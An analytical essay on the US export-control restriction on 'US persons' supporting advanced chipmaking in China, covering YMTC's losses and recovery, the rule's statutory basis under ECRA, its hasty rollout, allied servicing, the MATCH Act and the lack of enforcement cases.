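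YMTC's situation got worse at first. In December 2022 the United States put the company on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence even for goods meant for its older chips. YMTC then reportedly cut up to 10 per cent of its workforce, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff*, and Yole Group relayed a report that the company might postpone its second fab in Wuhan.

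The company has since recovered. Its parent applied in August 2026 to list in Shanghai, and Nordqvist (2026), in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*, gives these results from the prospectus:

| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.74 | −19.18 |
| 2024 | 45.20 | 6.77 |
| 2025 | 63.18 | 14.21 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 47.04 | 33.38 |

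By the second quarter of 2026, YMTC had 14 per cent of world NAND shipments and had passed Japan's Kioxia to take third place, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화* (황, 2026). YMTC aims to be the largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027 (Wang, 2026, *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*).

YMTC's profits are weak evidence about its engineering. *长存控股闯关IPO* (周, 2026), the Chinese magazine Caijing's analysis of the prospectus, reports that the company's average NAND price in the first quarter of 2026 was 173 per cent above its 2025 average, or 2.73 times as high. Revenue that quarter was 2.98 times the 2025 quarterly average, so higher prices account for nearly all of the rise. The 2023 loss is equally weak evidence that American measures worked, because the whole memory industry was losing money in a slump at the time.

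YMTC's technology is a better test of how the departures affected the company. YMTC released its 232-layer chip in the third quarter of 2022, when its American engineers were still there, so that chip reflects what the old team could do. The company's next design, Xtacking 4.0, followed in 2024, after the reported departures. YMTC thus kept developing new products, contrary to the gloomier forecasts.

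State-backed investors put about $7 billion into YMTC, and the company worked with Chinese suppliers to copy the parts it had bought from Lam, according to two sources in Pan's *Tech war*. By 2024 it had moved major production steps to machines from the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, but it still relied on ASML and Lam for key tools. The chips it made with Chinese equipment had more defects, and a smaller share of them worked, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2024).

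Those lower yields could reflect immature machines, the loss of American servicing, or the absence of engineers who knew how to track down faults. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of these problems because all three began at about the same time in the same factory. The December listing cannot have caused the October departures. From December onwards, however, American toolmakers would have needed licences to supply YMTC even if BIS had dropped the restriction on people, so YMTC's later difficulties with American parts and service do not show what effect that restriction had.

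AMEC's case comes closer to isolating the effect of losing people, because the company supplies tools and discloses what happens to its senior staff. But most of the Americans whose cases are public stayed, so it is a poor test of what happens when they leave. The tool controls also pushed Chinese fabs such as YMTC towards AMEC's machines, so its growth may be due more to reduced foreign competition than to how well it coped without American managers.

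*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls had hindered innovation. Affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. The study does not settle the matter either, because it covers export controls in general rather than the US persons restriction specifically, and research spending would also rise if a company had to rebuild expertise it had just lost.

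YMTC puts the cost of constant investment first among its risks, falling memory prices second and geopolitical friction third, according to 周's summary of its prospectus. The supply worries listed under geopolitical friction are about key machines and spare parts.

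## The legal debate over the rule's reach

No court appears to have ruled on the US persons restriction. The arguments about it come mainly from foreign governments and from companies that commented on the rule. BIS answered many of the companies when it revised the rule in October 2023.

### Authority over people and over technology

International law generally allows a state to regulate its own citizens wherever they live. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the US Supreme Court relied on this principle to uphold penalties against an American in France who had ignored a summons to testify in Washington. A state may also regulate companies organised under its law and everyone on its territory, so most of the definition of a US person is conventional. The rule's reach over green-card holders and refugees living abroad is doubtful, because they are not American nationals and the argument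 for regulating them depends on their right to live in the United States.

The objection to the rule is that it also affects foreign companies. As issued in October 2022, it could stop a Dutch company from sending an American employee to repair a Dutch machine in China, even though the employer, the machine and the factory were all foreign. Defenders usually reply that the rule placed no duty on the company itself, which could send a Dutch employee instead. In 2023 BIS nonetheless exempted Americans working for companies from allied countries, but not those working for Chinese companies.

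Rules that follow American technology into foreign products reach much further than the US persons restriction, because they bind whoever ships the product, regardless of nationality. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes a penalty of about $36 million that BIS imposed on the German company Bosch in June 2026. Two of Bosch's German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software in plants whose major components were products of American technology. Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would use the goods, so it needed American licences to supply them from Germany. Under a rule limited to US persons, German staff could have made the same sales without American licences.

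China has mostly attacked the October 2022 controls as a whole. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve American technological dominance. In December 2022 China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first stage of a formal dispute. The complaint covers "related services and technologies" as well as chips, so it could allow a challenge to the restriction on people. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security, and no ruling appears to have followed.

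Chinese officials and state media call American controls of this kind "long-arm jurisdiction". People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) applies the phrase to the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress aimed at allied toolmakers, and quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extra-jurisdictional". Jetten objects to American control of a Dutch company's exports, an objection that has much less force against a rule restricting what Americans may do.

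China's most similar response came in October 2025, when its commerce ministry barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to rare-earth mining, refining or magnet-making abroad without permission. It suspended the measure a month later during a trade truce. Because China claims the power to license its own citizens' work in foreign industries, it is badly placed to object in principle when the United States does the same.

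### Does ECRA cover chipmaking?

International law allows a state to regulate its citizens, but whether Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the power to do so is a separate question. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directs the President to control US persons' activities "relating to specific" weapons and foreign services, and chipmaking is not on the list. To connect chipmaking to that list, BIS announced in its "is informed" notice of October 2022 that helping to make advanced chips in China "could involve" support for missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

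The announcement is the part of the rule most open to legal challenge. In an is-informed notice, the government ordinarily tells the recipient something the recipient does not know, such as a customer's ties to a missile programme. In the October notice, it instead made a judgement about a whole class of factories, on the ground that their chips are good enough for weapons work, and disclosed no such information about any particular fab. The same reasoning could cover an American who helps a Chinese steelmaker, since missiles also need steel. Congress seems to have wanted a closer connection to weapons, because it wrote "specific" into the statute.

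BIS can reasonably answer that "relating to" is a broad phrase and that the thresholds for advanced chips keep its argument from extending to every useful industry. Restricting activities because they might contribute to weapons is also an old idea. BIS first restricted specific activities of US persons in 1991. According to BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a 1994 executive order directed it to keep Americans out of activities that "could contribute" to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. But BIS named ECRA as its authority for the 2022 rule, so the 1994 order may not justify a reading that the statute does not support.

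The answer works better for some parts of the rule than for others. Advanced processors have an obvious use in simulating nuclear explosions. NAND memory is harder to justify, and one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that there was no security reason to restrict NAND fabs because anyone could buy the chips. BIS replied that its threshold of 128 layers separated memory that was easy to buy from memory that raised concern. That reply is unconvincing because the American company Micron had been selling 176-layer memory since late 2020, including in consumer drives. BIS's objection in the 2022 rule itself, that China could make such chips at home, is a better argument because an embargo would not cut off a weapons laboratory with a domestic supplier.

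The link to weapons is weakest for the specified advanced tools. The 2022 rule required a licence in their case whatever the end use, so BIS was relying on the possibility that a tool would make a chip that would then help a weapons programme. BIS did not defend this link in its reply to a comment that no ally had connected chipmaking to weapons in this way.

In December 2022, two months after the rule came out, Congress amended ECRA's list through the defence authorisation act, replacing "foreign military intelligence services" with "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS can now control Americans' work for a foreign army without finding any connection to missiles or nuclear weapons. Supporters of the chip rule can argue that Congress amended the list and left the rule alone, while critics can answer that Congress did not add chipmaking. I would not put much weight on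 either argument, since the rule was so new. The amendment could help BIS defend a restriction on a fab known to serve the Chinese armed forces, but section 744.6(c)(2) applies to fabs with no known military customer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed using its new power in July 2024. Covington's *US Departments of Commerce and State Issue Proposed Rules* (2024) describes two proposals, one on military and intelligence bodies and the other on foreign security services, which expanded crime controls. The first would have required US persons to get a licence to support military end users, intelligence end users and what BIS called "military-production activity". An American abroad who bought foreign-made goods for such a customer would have needed a licence even if the goods were outside the EAR. The proposal's definition of support excluded administrative services and activities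 involving published information or fundamental research, among other work. Ordinary shipping lines and air carriers would have been exempt from the new controls but not from the older ones on weapons of mass destruction.

Neither proposal has become law. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists the military and intelligence rule at the final-rule stage. A later agenda, summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, describes it as a proposed rule expected within a year, which suggests that BIS may start again with a new draft. Neither summary mentions the companion rule on security services. According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24, which BIS had proposed to use for controls on intelligence end users, now contains the November 2026 restrictions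 on data centres.

### Five days' notice and no list of fabs

BIS usually gives an is-informed notice to a particular company, and must follow an oral notice with a written one within two working days. The regulations also let BIS notify everyone at once by amending the EAR, as it did here. The short time people had is a stronger ground for complaint than the method.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made more allowances for goods than for people. Goods already on a dock or aboard a ship on 7 October could travel under the old rules until 7 November. Foreign companies that used China to assemble or test certain advanced chips for customers elsewhere got a temporary licence lasting until April 2023. American engineers at Chinese fabs had five days before the restriction took effect, with no transition period.

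BIS defended its speed by citing the urgency of the threat. ECRA exempts rules like this one from the normal duties to publish a draft, take comments and delay the effective date. BIS also claimed the general exemption for military and foreign affairs. It accepted comments after issuing the rule, until 12 December 2022, and published its replies to 43 of them in October 2023.

ECRA also exempts BIS's decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that people usually rely on when they ask judges to strike down arbitrary regulations. Someone who lost a job over the rule could still argue that it was unconstitutional or that BIS had exceeded its statute, and a defendant charged with violating the rule could make the same arguments. Such a defendant would have a somewhat better chance now than in 2022, because in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told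 judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

Companies complained most about not knowing which fabs the rule covered. A supplier that could not tell would either abandon a lawful sale or apply for an unnecessary licence and perhaps lose the customer while waiting. Two suppliers might study the same fab and reach opposite conclusions, which would reward the less careful one. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it shared the concern about over-compliance but predicted that the problem would fade as people read its guidance, as had happened after it expanded its controls on military end users. It also said it "regrets that companies may have paused or ceased activities" that the rule did not restrict, but it did not mention individuals who had left their jobs for the same reason.

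BIS agreed with industry that naming companies on the Entity List was generally better than relying on section 744.6. But the lists it pointed to did little to help an engineer identify an advanced fab. The 13 organisations that BIS added in October 2023, for example, had developed AI models and AI chips for defence purposes.

The Entity List is also a poor substitute for the restriction on people, because it controls items subject to the EAR and leaves an American free to repair a Japanese machine that is not subject to them. BIS could have published a separate list of fabs for section 744.6. It would have gone out of date as factories upgraded, and some suppliers would have treated every unlisted fab as safe. But even a partial list would have spared many people from guessing which fabs were covered, and BIS never explained why it could not publish one with a warning that it was incomplete.

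### Citizenship and employment

The restriction fell hardest on a small group of Americans, many of them ethnic Chinese, who had taken lawful jobs in China and then found that some of their daily work might be a crime. The rule applies by citizenship and makes no distinction by ethnicity, but it mainly affected Chinese-born engineers with American passports because they were the Americans most likely to work for Chinese chip firms. The restriction came eight months after the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that civil-rights groups accused of encouraging suspicion of scientists of Chinese descent.

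In BIS's defence, people could apply for a licence or pass the restricted decisions to a colleague, and its guidance protected much ordinary work. But BIS expected to refuse most applications, and the guidance came too late for the Americans whom YMTC had reportedly already asked to leave.

The 2023 exclusion lifted the restriction for Americans at allied firms but kept it for those with Chinese employers. The distinction has a rationale, since a Dutch company, for example, must obey Dutch export controls and answer to a friendly government. Nearly all the people who had to choose between their job and their US citizenship worked for Chinese firms.

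I find the fairness objection strong against the way BIS introduced the rule, but weaker against the rule itself. Governments have long restricted what their citizens may do for a military rival, but BIS could have given more than five days' warning and had its guidance ready on the first day.

### Servicing by allied companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot use section 744.6 to license the work of a Dutch or Japanese engineer outside the United States, however it words the rule, but it can threaten foreigners indirectly. In 2023 it warned that foreigners who supply uncontrolled items for restricted uses in China, or direct US persons to do so, could be added to the Entity List. It cited its December 2022 listings, which included YMTC, as an example. The threat is credible against a Chinese company but much less so against ASML, because listing ASML would also disrupt the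 supply of machines that American chipmakers need.

The United States has therefore mostly tried to persuade its allies to act. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own export controls on advanced tools in 2023, but machines already in China still needed maintenance. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said the United States was asking allies to stop their companies from servicing certain tools for Chinese customers.

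The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies instead of relying on persuasion. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill covers every facility run by Huawei, SMIC, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, and would cut them off from foreign exports, servicing and technical support. Naming the companies would spare suppliers much of the guesswork that section 744.6 requires. If allies could not show progress within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. The text introduced in the House, published by the U.S. Congress, requires regulations by the same deadline and again every year.

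The bill would apply regardless of anyone's nationality. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's etching machines all rely on some American technology, which the United States would use to claim control over them. A company that kept servicing the machines in breach of the rules could be fined, have its assets seized or lose access to American technology. This would close the biggest gap in the US persons restriction, but by extending the kind of jurisdiction that allies most dislike.

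The Dutch government told Politico in November 2026 that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might no longer be able to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Darroch (2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*) reported on 7 December that Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

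### The enforcement record

No prosecution, penalty or court challenge under section 744.6(c)(2) appears to be public. Miller & Chevalier say BIS enforced its chip controls aggressively in 2025 and early 2026, but the cases they highlight all concern items rather than the activities of US persons. Besides Bosch, they include Cadence Design Systems, which admitted to exporting chip-design tools without a licence and faced combined penalties of $140 million. Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions, over chipmaking machines sent from South Korea without a licence. The survey covers only selected cases, so a small settlement elsewhere remains possible.

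The lack of cases does not show that everyone obeyed. Many companies stopped more work than they had to, and the 2023 exclusion made much of the remaining work legal. Breaches would also be hard to find. An unlicensed export leaves invoices and customs records, whereas an American who repairs a Japanese machine inside a Chinese fab may leave no trace outside the building.

BIS's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for the 2026 fiscal year, so it will soon have more people to look for violations. It has asked for a further increase that would more than double its enforcement team. The government generally has five years to bring a case, so it has until October 2027 to act on conduct from October 2022.
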